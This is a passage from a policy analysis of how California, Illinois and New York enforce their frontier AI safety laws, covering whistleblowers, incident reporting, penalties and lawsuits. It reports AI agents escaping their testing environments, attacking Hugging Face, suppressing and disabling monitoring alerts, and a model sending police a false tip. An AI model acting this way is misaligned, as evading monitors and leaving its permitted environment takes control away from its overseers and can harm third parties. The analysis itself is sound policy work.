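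California charges developers no fee under SB 53, so the state's ordinary budget presumably covers Cal OES's costs. Legislative staff expected these to be a few million dollars a year, which is small for a state of California's size. But the AI work has to compete for funding with work on wildfires, earthquakes and floods, and a governor seeking savings could cut its budget without changing the law.

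Charging the companies makes the office's funding more dependable, and it seems fair that firms with over $500 million in revenue should pay to have their own risks checked. Even the hypothetical $1 million share would be only 0.2% of revenue for a company just above that threshold. But a handful of companies will pay the whole bill, which gives them a reason to complain whenever the office wants to hire more experts. Banks and insurers already pay DFS in a similar way, so the department should be used to such complaints.

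## Where can employees and the public take a warning?

A company may fail to report an incident because it has not noticed it or does not want to disclose it. The attack on Hugging Face lasted about two and a half days. OpenAI says it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it, days later, according to the California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*. The complaint also alleges that for weeks beforehand OpenAI ignored or missed signs that its AI agents had escaped their testing environment.

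Employees may notice signs like these before managers act on them. They also know whether the company ran the tests its framework promises, which nobody can tell from its website. In *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, Bullock and Arnold (2025) argue that protecting whistleblowers helps governments enforce the law and learn about risks. California and Illinois wrote such protections into their AI laws, while New York relies on its general labour law.

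### California: who can report, and to whom?

SB 53 gives special protection to **covered employees**, meaning those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report that the developer has broken SB 53, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public resulting from a catastrophic risk. They need reasonable cause to believe this, but not proof. The developer may not retaliate or use a contract or company policy to prevent the report.

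A covered employee can report to the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager with authority over the employee, or another covered employee who can investigate or fix the problem. The list does not include journalists or Cal OES. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* adds that "federal authority" may not include members of Congress.

Other employees have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects them when they report a violation of law to a government agency. That includes violations of SB 53, so it would protect an accountant who discovers that the company hid a critical safety incident and tells either Cal OES or the attorney general. But it would not protect the accountant for reporting a danger that breaks no law.

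SB 53's whistleblower provisions protect "covered employees," but it is unclear how many people that term includes. The Institute for Law & AI suggests it could include anyone who works on information security, because the provisions treat the theft of model weights as a critical safety incident even if it damages only property. On a narrower reading, it could include only safety staff who deal with catastrophic risk. Until a court decides, many employees will have to guess whether they qualify before they report a concern.

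Neither law covers independent contractors, although AI companies often hire them to test models for dangerous behaviour. Early drafts of SB 53 protected them. San Francisco Public Press' *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (2025) reports that legislators narrowed the protections between 2 and 5 September 2025, although Newsom's expert panel had recommended including contractors. Sunny Gandhi of Encode told the newspaper that companies feared for their trade secrets and that too many insiders might use the protections unfairly. SB 53 protects only reports made to officials or to people inside the company, so this argument is weaker than it would be against protecting leaks to the press.

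A covered employee can report a violation or a catastrophic risk before any harm occurs. The San Francisco Public Press also says that employees generally have no protection until somebody has been hurt, unless they can predict a catastrophe, but this seems to misread the law. The list of critical safety incidents, most of which require harm, determines which employees are covered, not what they may report.

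The high threshold for catastrophic risk is a more serious problem. An employee who expects a model to kill 20 people has no special protection for saying so, unless the company has also broken SB 53.

### What happens to a warning in California?

Covered employees can call the attorney general's existing whistleblower hotline, which refers calls to the appropriate government authority. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and give anyone who uses it monthly updates on the company's investigation. They therefore need a way to reply to an anonymous employee, such as a case number the employee can look up. Every quarter, they must share the warnings and the company's responses with officers and directors, except any whom the employee accuses.

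Under SB 53, a person needs only a good-faith belief to use the internal channel, but needs reasonable cause to be protected from retaliation. The Institute for Law & AI points out that someone could therefore use the channel properly and still have no claim under the law if the company identified and punished them. SB 53 does not expressly forbid a company from trying to find out who sent a warning.

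SB 53 places fewer obligations on the state than on the company, and does not require the attorney general to review an employee's warning or send updates. The attorney general and Cal OES may share the warning on the same terms as an incident report, and those terms do not mention the risk of exposing the employee. A separate rule for the hotline requires officials to keep a caller's identity confidential during their initial review, so a caller has some protection that someone who writes a letter may lack.

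From 1 January 2027, the attorney general must also give the governor and legislature an annual report on the warnings from covered employees that the office has reviewed. The information must be anonymous and aggregated, and must not compromise an employee's confidentiality. These limits could rule out even a brief description of an unusual warning, because an employer might work out who sent it.

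The report could still be useful alongside Cal OES's annual report on incidents. If the attorney general reviewed six warnings in a year when Cal OES reviewed no incidents, legislators would have good reason to ask whether companies were hiding incidents or the law defined them too narrowly.

### How can an employee sue over retaliation?

A covered employee who is fired after making a report can sue under SB 53. The employee must show that the report was more likely than not a contributing factor in the dismissal. The company then has to prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed the employee anyway for legitimate, independent reasons. For example, a critical performance review would help the company's case much more if it was written before the report.

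The court can order temporary relief before the case ends, and must consider whether refusing it would discourage other employees from coming forward. An appeal does not suspend the order. An employee who wins can recover reasonable lawyers' fees.

Commentators disagree about whether the employee can recover anything else. Regulatory Oversight says relief is limited to injunctions and lawyers' fees, and *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* (Luskin, 2025) criticizes the law for not specifying back pay or other compensation. The Institute for Law & AI expects damages to be available. The institute's view is better supported by the text of SB 53, under which the law's remedies are in addition to those under other state laws.

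Employees who reported a violation could therefore also seek damages under the general whistleblower law. An employee who reported a danger that broke no law might have to rely on California's common-law claim for wrongful dismissal, which Luskin considers a significant protection.

The state can also fine an employer up to $10,000 for each violation of the whistleblower rules. That is a small amount for a company with more than $500 million in revenue, so the threat of a lawsuit matters more.

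### Illinois: two offices, but no remedy of its own

The Illinois Act also protects covered employees, defined almost as in California, and lets them report the same kinds of danger and violation. It adds IEMA-OHS, the agency that receives the company's own reports, to the list of recipients, so an employee can warn that agency, the attorney general, or both. Covered employees may also use the attorney general's Workplace Rights Hotline. Large developers must offer the same kind of anonymous internal channel as in California, with monthly updates.

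The Illinois act forbids retaliation but provides no remedy for it. The General Assembly's text omits California's rules on lawsuits over retaliation and states that the act creates no private right to sue. It also leaves retaliation off the list of violations for which the attorney general can seek a penalty.

Employees will need to use Illinois's general Whistleblower Act instead, which the AI law expressly leaves intact. Since January 2025, that act has protected employees who believe in good faith that their employer is breaking the law or poses a substantial and specific danger to employees or the public. They can sue for reinstatement and lost pay. The act doesn't require a threat to more than 50 people and isn't limited to safety staff, so whether someone is a covered employee matters much less in Illinois than in California.

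Illinois does not require an annual report on employees' warnings, but IEMA-OHS could include those warnings in its annual report on incidents as information relevant to frontier model safety.

### New York: no whistleblower section, but a broad general law

Neither the RAISE Act as passed in June 2025 nor its March 2026 rewrite has a whistleblower section.

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), as introduced that March, would have protected employees who warned the company or the attorney general about an unreasonable or substantial risk of critical harm, even if the company was obeying the law. It would also have covered corporate officers and the contractors and unpaid advisers who work on critical risks. A company that retaliated could have had to pay the employee up to $10,000 per violation. Legislators dropped these protections before the bill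 passed.

Section 740 of New York's Labor Law, which legislators greatly expanded in 2021, still protects employees who tell a supervisor or public body about something they reasonably believe is illegal or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. According to the Greater Rochester Chamber's *NYS Whistleblower Protection Act*, it also covers former employees and individual independent contractors. Covered workers have two years to sue over retaliation and can seek reinstatement, lost pay and, in the worst cases, punitive damages.

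Before going to a public body, an employee must normally make a good-faith effort to tell a supervisor and give the company a reasonable chance to fix the problem. Exceptions include imminent and serious danger, a reasonable fear that the company would destroy evidence, and a reasonable belief that the supervisor already knows and will not act. The California and Illinois AI laws, by contrast, let covered employees go straight to the state.

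| | California | Illinois | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| State offices that the AI law names for employees' warnings | Attorney general | IEMA-OHS and attorney general | None |
| Protection for other employees who report a violation | Yes, general law | Yes, general law | Yes, general law |
| Protection for other employees who report a danger that breaks no law | Generally no | Yes, general law | Yes, general law |
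| Protection for independent contractors | No | Depends on how independent they are | Yes, for individuals |
| Anonymous internal channel at large developers | Required | Required | Not required |
| Annual state report on employees' warnings | From 2027 | None | None |

New York therefore protects more workers than California does, even though its AI law has no whistleblower section. But many leading AI companies are based in California, and the Institute for Law & AI notes that California's whistleblower law applies to people with employment contracts under that state's law. California's system, the narrowest of the three, may therefore cover many of the people who know most about frontier models.

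### Can members of the public report an incident?

Each receiving office must provide a way for the public to report critical safety incidents. Cal OES already accepts confidential reports through its online portal. A victim, a security researcher or a rival company could use it, but they would have to say whether the incident involved a company's internal use of its model, which an outsider may not know.

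The offices must review reports from developers but can choose whether to review reports from the public. Some discretion makes sense because an open web form attracts mistakes, jokes and spam. AI models can now fill in such forms themselves, as Claude did when it sent the Philadelphia police a false tip. But the offices could also lawfully ignore a detailed report from a hospital whose patient had been injured. A better rule would require the offices to review any report from someone who credibly claims that a model harmed them or attacked their computers.

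The narrow definition of a critical safety incident also limits what victims can report. As California reads that definition, the reporting system would not have covered even a report from Hugging Face about the July attack.

CalMatters (2025) says Cal OES's annual report will cover incidents reported by the public as well as by large developers. However, the law requires the report to cover only incidents that the office has reviewed, so it may omit incidents that the public reported but the office never reviewed.

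The public channel is also poorly suited to complaints that a company has broken its own framework. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, has made two such complaints about OpenAI in the press. In February 2026, it alleged that the release of GPT-5.3-Codex violated SB 53. OpenAI disputes the allegation, and the attorney general's office told Fortune (2026) that it could not confirm or deny any investigation. In September, the group said OpenAI had failed to publish promised risk assessments for newer models, including assessments of loss of control (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*).

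Outside groups cannot sue under the AI laws. In November, four organisations instead sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX under California's general unfair-competition law (Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026)).

### One employee's warning in three states

Suppose in March 2028 an engineer at a large developer is testing whether a new model can evade monitoring. She learns that managers have put the model into wide use internally without finishing a test that the company's framework requires. Her early results suggest that the model could attack a power grid without human help and cause billions of dollars in damage. Nothing has gone wrong yet, so the company has no critical safety incident to report.

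**If she works in California**, she is a covered employee and can report both the danger and the broken framework directly to the attorney general. Her warning may count towards the attorney general's annual report, but Cal OES will hear about it only if she or the attorney general passes it on. Meanwhile, Cal OES may have a reassuring quarterly summary from the company that the attorney general has never seen.

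An employee in Illinois can send the same warning to both IEMA-OHS and the attorney general. IEMA-OHS can compare it with the company's summary, but the act does not require either office to review the warning. If the company fires her, she will have to sue under the general Whistleblower Act.

**In New York**, the employee has to choose an office herself. DIGIT receives the company's summaries, while the attorney general can sue the company for breaking its framework. She would normally have to tell a supervisor first, but she may be able to skip that step because her managers already know the test is unfinished and chose to go ahead. The RAISE Act requires DIGIT to consider forwarding a company's incident report to the attorney general, but it doesn't require the same for her letter.

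New York's general law would protect a self-employed contractor with the same evidence, and Illinois's might. In California, the contractor could use Cal OES's public portal, but the office would not have to read the report, and the company could end the contract without breaking the state's whistleblower laws.

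## Who can penalise a company, and for what?

In all three states, only the attorney general can seek the main penalties, and only from large frontier developers. The attorney general has to sue and convince a court. DIGIT and IEMA-OHS can impose smaller penalties themselves when a large developer fails to register properly, but Cal OES cannot impose any.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
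| Most a court can award for a first violation | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| Most for each later violation | $1 million | $3 million | $3 million |
| Agency penalty for registration failures | None | $1,000 a day | $1,000 a day |
| Penalty for smaller developers | None | None | None |
| Where penalties go | Not stated | Not stated | A fund named after the attorney general |

### What can an attorney general sue for?

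The California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) makes a large developer liable for four kinds of failure, and New York and Illinois use the same list:

- not publishing or sending a compliant document that the law requires, such as a framework, a transparency report or an internal-use risk summary;
- making a false or misleading statement that the law forbids;
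- not reporting a critical safety incident as the law requires;
- not following its own frontier AI framework.

Illinois adds a fifth, which is failing to have an independent audit.

A published document must also be "compliant", so a transparency report that leaves out how far outside evaluators were involved does not meet the requirement. A company that reports an incident to Cal OES on day 20 has probably also failed to report it "as required", because the law gives it 15 days.

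It is less clear whether the penalty covers a failure to give the 24-hour warning. California's law requires a developer to "disclose" an incident that threatens imminent death or injury, but penalises a failure to "report" one. A company that warned nobody could argue that the penalty does not apply. A court would probably reject that argument, since the duties to disclose and to report are both in the section that the penalty refers to.

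California's maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. The New York State Senate's *Violations* (2026) sets the maximum at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, and Illinois uses the same figures. The amount depends on the severity of the violation, but none of the laws explains how to measure severity. The laws set no minimum, so a court could impose a $10,000 penalty for a minor lapse.

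New York's original RAISE Act, reproduced in Counsel Stack's *Violations* (2026), set maximum penalties ten times higher than the current ones, at $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for any later one. It also let the attorney general ask for an injunction, which is a court order to do something or stop doing it. The penalty section of the replacement provides only for monetary penalties, as do those of California's and Illinois's laws. An attorney general who wants a court to stop a company from running a dangerous model therefore has to rely on another law.

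### What can the agencies penalise themselves?

DIGIT and IEMA-OHS can penalise a company without going to court first. After giving the company notice and a hearing, they can charge it $1,000 for each day it fails to file a disclosure statement or to correct false information in one. They can also levy "an amount equal to the assessments owed" if the company has not paid its share of the office's costs.

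Only the attorney general can enforce the Illinois Act's million-dollar penalties, but IEMA-OHS has power over registration. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) overlooks that power when it tells clients that only the attorney general can enforce the Act.

The daily charge does not apply to a company that files its statement on time but doesn't pay. The agency can levy the amount owed, but the laws do not make clear whether this is the original debt or a penalty on top of it. A company that ignores a $1 million bill would end up paying $2 million if the levy is a penalty, but would lose little by paying late if it is only the debt.

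It is also unclear when the daily charge for false information starts. Suppose a company leaves a major owner off its statement, and the agency finds out a year later. If the charge runs from the day of filing, the company would owe $365,000. But the charge is for each day the company "fails to correct" the information, which could mean it starts only once the company knows about the mistake. In that case, a company that fixed the mistake the day it found out would owe nothing.

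An attorney general might be able to seek a larger penalty, of up to $1 million, for the same failure, because a disclosure statement is arguably a document that the law requires a company to "transmit". An unregistered company could then owe both that penalty and the daily charge, since the agencies' penalties are in addition to any others under the law. The company's best reply would be that the laws use "file" for disclosure statements and "transmit" for other documents, such as risk summaries.

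SB 53's only section on penalties for breaking its reporting and publication rules does not mention Cal OES. If a large developer stops sending its quarterly summaries, Cal OES can write to the company and, if that fails, ask the attorney general to sue. Cal OES would then need to explain the problem to lawyers who have probably never seen the company's earlier summaries.

### Which duties have no penalty behind them?

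Every frontier developer must report critical safety incidents, but the penalties for failing to report apply only to large developers. Suppose a start-up with $50 million in revenue had run the furnace in the earlier example and told nobody that its model had injured a technician. It would have broken the law in all three states but owed no penalty under any of the three acts.

Smaller developers also face no penalty under these laws for skipping a transparency report or misleading people about catastrophic risk.

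California's legislators say in SB 53's findings that they wanted to avoid "burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". That is a good reason to excuse small companies from quarterly filings, but a weaker one for letting them hide an injury without penalty, especially since a company that has trained a model with more than 10^26 operations is not obviously behind the frontier. Even without the exemption, courts could have set a low penalty for a small company's minor lapse, because the $1 million is only a maximum.

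The duty still has some value without a penalty, because most companies try to obey the law. A start-up that wants investment or large customers will also often have to promise that it complies. But the companies most likely to ignore the duty are also the least likely to care about such promises.

From 1 January 2027, the Illinois attorney general can sue a company over an unreported incident, a false statement, or a missing transparency report or risk summary. The duties to publish a framework and have an audit begin on 1 January 2028, so a company cannot be penalised for lacking either before then. Even during 2028, a missing audit will be hard to prove, because the law requires a company to hire an auditor "annually" but doesn't say by what date.

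It is less clear whether Illinois could penalise a company in 2027 for breaking its framework. Large developers already have frameworks because California requires them. Illinois's definition of a framework covers any documented protocols for managing catastrophic risk, and its penalty applies to a developer that "fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework". Read literally, that would include a framework published for California. The company would argue that Illinois does not require it to comply with any framework until 2028, and a court would probably agree.

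The ban on false statements has no such delay. If a company tells the public in 2027 that it is following its framework when it knows it isn't, Illinois can sue over the statement even if it cannot sue over the breach.

### How much could a company owe?

Suppose the company in the furnace example is a large developer, with revenue just above $500 million, and tells none of the four state offices about the injury. If each state treats this as one first violation, the maximum penalty is $1 million per state, or $3 million in total. The table compares this with other penalties.

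| Invented case | Maximum penalty | Share of $500 million revenue |
|---|---|---|
| One unreported incident, in one state | $1 million | 0.2% |
| The same incident, unreported in all three states | $3 million | 0.6% |
| 60 days unregistered in New York | $60,000 | 0.012% |
| One first violation under the original RAISE Act | $10 million | 2% |
| One later violation under the original RAISE Act | $30 million | 6% |

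The 60-day figure leaves out any unpaid share of DIGIT's costs, which could easily exceed the penalty. At $1,000 a day, a company would have to stay unregistered for more than two and a half years to owe $1 million in daily charges.

These percentages are for the smallest company that counts as large. A developer with $20 billion in annual revenue takes in $3 million about every 80 minutes.

Illinois is the only state whose law specifies where penalty money goes. All civil penalties collected under the act go into the Attorney General Court Ordered and Voluntary Compliance Payment Projects Fund. The wording covers "any civil penalties", so the daily charges that IEMA-OHS imposes seem to go there too. IEMA-OHS therefore has no financial reason to penalise companies, while the attorney general may have a slight one. The penalty sections of SB 53 and the RAISE Act name no fund, so each state's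 ordinary rules for penalty money presumably apply.

### What counts as one violation?

The totals above assume that each state would count a single violation, but none of the laws defines "violation". How states count violations could affect the totals far more than the size of the cap.

A company that publishes its framework 100 days late in California could owe up to $1 million if the missing document is one violation, or up to $100 million if each day is a separate violation. In New York and Illinois, the company has the better argument for a single violation. The registration penalties in those states' laws expressly run "for each day" and the attorney general's penalties do not, which suggests that legislators did not intend the latter to accrue daily. California's SB 53 has no registration penalty for comparison, but nothing in its text indicates a daily count.

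Other failures are harder to count. A company that puts the same false sentence in a transparency report, a blog post and a letter to Cal OES may have made one misleading statement or three. A company that releases four models without running a test it promised may have broken its framework four times, or only once, when it decided to drop the test. In Illinois, a company that hides an incident has failed to report it to two offices, and the attorney general could argue that each failure is a separate violation.

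New York and Illinois also have to decide what counts as a "subsequent violation". Suppose an attorney general proves five violations in a single lawsuit. If the first counts at $1 million and the other four at $3 million each, the maximum penalty is $13 million. But the term might cover only violations committed after a court has already penalised the company, since only then has the company clearly ignored a warning. The maximum would then be $5 million, as it would be in California.

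Courts often read unclear penalty provisions narrowly, which favours the lower figures. Until a judge rules on the question, an attorney general can threaten the higher figures in settlement talks, and a cautious company may take the threat seriously.

### Can anyone else sue?

The New York and Illinois laws expressly exclude a private right of action, so a person harmed by a violation cannot sue under them. California's law has much the same effect because "only" the attorney general can recover its civil penalty, although a covered employee can sue over retaliation.

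These limits apply only to claims under the AI laws. The California and Illinois acts both say that they do not limit rights or remedies under existing law. The technician with the burned hand could sue the developer for negligence and cite the company's own framework as evidence of the precautions it knew it should take. New York's penalty section adds that a large developer may argue that another person or factor was responsible for the harm. That could help a company if, for example, a laboratory had disabled a safety switch, but it would be a weak defence for failing to report the incident.

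California's Unfair Competition Law is the most obvious alternative for a prosecutor. It forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, with civil penalties of up to $2,500 per violation. The attorney general, district attorneys, and some city and county lawyers can sue under it. Private parties who have lost money or property can also sue, but cannot collect these penalties.

Because the law covers "unlawful" practices, a prosecutor could try to use a breach of SB 53 as the unlawful act. This might allow penalties against a smaller developer that hid an incident, even though SB 53 itself sets none. The developer would object that the legislature deliberately left small companies out and gave enforcement to the attorney general alone. The prosecutor could reply that SB 53 preserves existing remedies. No court has yet decided the question.

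Penalties of $2,500 per violation can add up to a large sum. In 2022, a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh implants. The courts had counted individual communications as separate violations, at $1,250 each.

New York's attorney general can use the state's Executive Law against repeated or persistent fraud or illegality in business, and ask for an injunction and repayment to victims. A single missed report might not qualify. Illinois's Consumer Fraud Act lets the attorney general and county prosecutors sue over deceptive or unfair practices, so it applies more naturally when a company lies to customers than when it only hides an incident from the state.

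### Are the penalties high enough to deter?

A company deciding whether to break one of these laws will compare the likely penalty with what it saves. If it thinks there is a one in five chance that the states will discover a hidden incident, a $3 million maximum penalty has an expected cost of at most $600,000. Following a framework can cost much more. According to Quiroz-Gutierrez, OpenAI has said that stronger security for training and testing its models brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". If a promised test would delay a major release by a month, the delay could cost a large company far more than a $1 million penalty.

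The penalties are also low relative to the harm that these laws address. The maximum for a first breach of a framework is $1 million, while a risk counts as catastrophic at $1 billion in property damage.

The main argument for low caps is that the laws are new and vague in places. Companies do not yet know what "loss of control" means or how much detail a risk summary needs. If a wrong guess could bring a $30 million penalty, a company might report every trivial event or commit to almost nothing in its framework. But a high cap need not have that effect, because courts can set lower penalties for honest mistakes. Legislators could also have kept the original New York figures for deliberate violations only.

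A lawsuit by an attorney general can harm a company beyond the penalty itself. It attracts publicity, takes up senior staff's time, and can make internal emails public. A court's finding that a company broke its own safety promises would help anyone who later sued it for negligence, and might worry a hospital or bank about to sign a contract with it. OpenAI was already facing lawsuits from at least eight states over alleged harm to chatbot users when California sued it in November, as Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*. A damaging finding could cost a company in that position much more than $1 million.

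Publicity works well against a company that visibly breaks its published framework, but it does little against one that hides an incident, because nobody outside the company knows about it. The penalty caps therefore seem most inadequate for unreported incidents, where discovery is least likely and deterrence depends more on the penalty.

### Has anyone enforced SB 53 yet?

No penalty case under SB 53 had become public by 6 December 2026. The Midas Project has made at least two public allegations against OpenAI under the law. California's attorney general has sued OpenAI, but under other laws.

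#### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

The Midas Project's first complaint, in February 2026, concerned OpenAI's coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. It was the first model OpenAI had rated a "high" cybersecurity risk. OpenAI's framework requires special safeguards for models with that rating, to prevent them from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding what they can do. The Midas Project said that OpenAI appeared to have released the model without these safeguards, as Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*.

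OpenAI told Nolan that it was "confident in our compliance with frontier safety laws, including SB 53". It conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous, but said the safeguards were necessary only for a model that also had long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. According to OpenAI's tests and internal experts, GPT-5.3-Codex lacked that ability.

The Midas Project replied that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model already led public benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. It also argued that OpenAI should have cleared up any ambiguity before the release. OpenAI has acknowledged that it has no definitive measure of long-range autonomy and relies on substitute tests. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at Encode, which sponsored SB 53, said the framework did not look ambiguous to him.

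The attorney general's office, which would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, has not publicly said whether it thinks OpenAI broke the law.

If the case reached court, the judge would have to interpret a document that OpenAI wrote. SB 53 protects false statements that a company makes in good faith and on reasonable grounds, but it has no similar defence for breaking a framework. OpenAI's honest belief that it was complying could therefore defeat a claim that it misled the public, but it might help less against a claim that it broke the framework. Its stronger argument there would be that a court should not penalise a company for breaking an unclear promise. If courts accept that argument too readily, companies will have a reason to write unclear frameworks.

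Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, called the alleged breach "especially embarrassing" because SB 53 requires little more than honesty about a plan the company chose itself.

The group's September complaint, about missing risk assessments for newer models, alleges a different kind of violation. If OpenAI left a required summary out of a transparency report, a court could find that it failed to publish a compliant document without deciding whether the models were safe. Forlini reports that the allegation covers more than one release, so the attorney general could argue that each was a separate violation.

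#### The lawsuit over the Hugging Face attack

In September, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced a formal investigation of the Hugging Face attack. His office said it was also monitoring the AI industry's compliance with state law (California Attorney General, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). Bonta said at the time that his team was "looking very closely" at OpenAI and Anthropic (Cheng, *Rob Bonta*, 2026).

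The lawsuit that followed on 16 November names the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC. The front page of the California Attorney General's complaint cites the Unfair Competition Law and the state's public nuisance law, not SB 53's penalty section. *Vinyas's Shortform* (Vinyas, 2026), a LessWrong post, breaks down the claims in the same way. The attorney general alleges that OpenAI misled the public and endangered it by developing powerful models without adequate safeguards.

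Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that the state is seeking $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. The state also wants OpenAI to return improperly obtained money, give up any profits from the alleged violations, and change its practices under a court order.

OpenAI told investigators that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but it had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents. If a court counted 80 violations by each of the two defendants, the civil penalties would come to $400,000, which is less than SB 53's maximum for a single violation. If it counted each of the roughly 700 agents in the Hugging Face attack, they would come to $3.5 million. The total could be much higher if it counted every misleading statement that reached a customer. But the demands for profits and a court order probably matter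 more to OpenAI than these penalties.

OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told Boone that the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. He said the company had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and cooperated with the attorney general. According to the complaint, however, OpenAI answered subpoenas with public information, blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages, and would not give details of all the incidents it knew about.

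Some of the allegations resemble violations of SB 53. The complaint alleges that OpenAI made misleading statements about its safeguards and did not follow its internal policies. The attorney general has not explained why the case does not rest on SB 53, but the older laws have clear advantages. Under SB 53, the state would have to show that the statements concerned catastrophic risk or OpenAI's framework, and that the policies were part of the framework. The Unfair Competition Law covers misleading statements about safety in general, and it lets a court order OpenAI to change its practices.

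Another possible SB 53 violation is a failure to report an incident. According to Boone's description of the complaint, OpenAI reported in early October that agents it used internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. If this met SB 53's test for deception of the developer, OpenAI had 15 days to tell Cal OES. Incident reports are exempt from public-records requests, so outsiders cannot easily find out whether OpenAI filed one.

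## Who can change the rules, and can federal rules replace them?

Each legislature can amend its own AI law. Of the offices that receive reports, only New York's DIGIT has a general power to add duties for developers without a new law. All three laws let companies meet some state duties by following a federal standard, and Congress could override the laws entirely.

### New York: an office that can add duties

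The RAISE Act authorises DIGIT to adopt regulations "as needed" to implement the law. It also lets the office consider extra reporting or publication requirements that would promote safety and transparency. Examples in the New York State Senate's text include providing information after a critical safety incident and sending frontier AI frameworks to DIGIT, neither of which the statute itself requires.

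DIGIT could go beyond those examples and require reports of near misses, such as a model breaking into another company's servers without hurting anyone. These would be separate reports, so DIGIT would not have to redefine "critical safety incident". If a large developer ignored the rule, the attorney general could probably seek a penalty, since the law penalises failing to transmit a document required "under this article".

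A developer might challenge such a rule in court. In *Boreali v. Axelrod* (1987), New York's highest court struck down a health agency's restrictions on indoor smoking, partly because legislators had repeatedly tried and failed to agree on restrictions. The developer could point out that the original RAISE Act included a duty to report some dangers before anyone was hurt, that legislators removed it, and that DIGIT was putting it back. DIGIT could reply that the legislature expressly invited it to consider more reporting. DIGIT's argument seems stronger, although the developer might claim that "consider" allows DIGIT only to study new requirements, not impose them.

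A regulation cannot contradict the statute, so DIGIT cannot raise the $3 million penalty cap or lower the $500 million revenue threshold. A later superintendent could repeal any duties that DIGIT adds, but not the ones in the statute.

### Illinois and California: most changes need a new law

The Illinois Act does not give IEMA-OHS a general power to make rules, and neither does the state's general administrative law. The Illinois Administrative Procedure Act sets out how agencies make rules and requires rules of practice for formal hearings, but it does not let an agency add duties to every law it administers. IEMA-OHS makes detailed rules on radiation under other statutes, but those statutes cover only their own subjects.

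Illinois courts accept that an agency has the powers its statute implies. The act requires IEMA-OHS to charge developers, so the agency could probably adopt a method for dividing its costs among them. It would have more trouble justifying a compulsory follow-up report.

California's SB 53 lets Cal OES adopt regulations only to designate federal standards that companies may follow instead of the state's reporting rules. The office could publish advice on what "loss of control" means, but developers would not have to follow it. California's Administrative Procedure Act generally forbids agencies from enforcing general rules they have issued only as guidelines.

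Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) criticises SB 53 for lacking "updateability". The group wants any federal law to let agencies start formal standard-setting and hold companies to the resulting standards. DIGIT's power over reporting is much narrower, so the usual objection that unelected officials should not decide how much risk is acceptable applies less to it. That power would be useful in California and Illinois too, because an office that finds an important question missing from its form should not have to wait for a new law to make companies answer it.

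### What does California's Department of Technology review?

The California Department of Technology must advise the state legislature by 1 January 2027, and every year after that, on whether to change the definitions that decide which models and companies SB 53 covers. It accepted public comments until 1 June 2026.

The department must consider whether a company can tell if the law will apply to a model before training it, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders can check the result. These aims can conflict. Developers can easily apply a compute threshold, but outsiders can usually only estimate how many operations a model took to train. Tests for dangerous capabilities would track the danger more closely, but nobody can run them until the model exists.

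Updating the threshold to keep pace with the newest models could also exempt older models that are no safer than before. If the newest models use far more than 10^26 operations, the department could recommend a higher threshold, which would exclude models just above the current one.

The department could also recommend a different test for large developers. SB 53 directs it to aim for "well-resourced" companies, but the current test measures only revenue. A start-up that has raised $3 billion and earns $100 million a year is well resourced but does not count as large, though it would under a test based on spending.

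The department does not have to review the definitions of catastrophic risk or critical safety incident, so it can meet all its duties without examining the injury requirement that kept the Hugging Face attack outside SB 53.

A recommendation has no effect until California's legislature passes a bill, and that bill would apply only in California. New York and Illinois would keep their current definitions until their own legislatures acted, so a company could count as a large developer in one state but not in another.

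### How can a company comply through a federal standard?

The state must first designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document. Cal OES and DIGIT may do this by regulation. IEMA-OHS "shall" do it on its website, in consultation with the attorney general, but only once a federal standard meets the act's criteria.

In every state, the federal standard's incident-reporting requirements must be substantially equivalent to the state's or stricter. A federal deadline of ten days might therefore qualify in California, which allows 15 days, but not in New York or Illinois, which allow 72 hours. The standard must also be intended to assess, detect or mitigate catastrophic risk. It does not have to require reports to the state.

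The Illinois General Assembly added two conditions. The federal standard must address catastrophic risk in ways substantially equivalent to the Illinois Act, and it must require large developers to have independent audits of their risk assessments and incident reporting.

Once the state has designated a federal standard, a company opts in by declaring to the receiving office that it intends to meet that standard. None of the laws requires the office to approve the declaration. The state then treats the company as compliant to the extent that it meets the federal standard. If the company fails to meet it, it also violates the state law, so it could face federal and state penalties for the same missed report. The company can return to the state's rules by revoking its declaration.

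| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who designates the standard | Cal OES | DIGIT | IEMA-OHS |
| State duties it can replace | Incident reporting | Incident reporting | Potentially the whole act |
| Must it require audits? | No | No | Yes |
| Must companies send the state copies of federal incident reports? | No | Yes | No |

In the text reproduced by AGORA, California's clause covers compliance with "this section", which requires the ordinary incident report and the 24-hour warning. The duties to publish a framework and send internal-use risk summaries are in a different section, so they would still apply. New York's clause has much the same scope.

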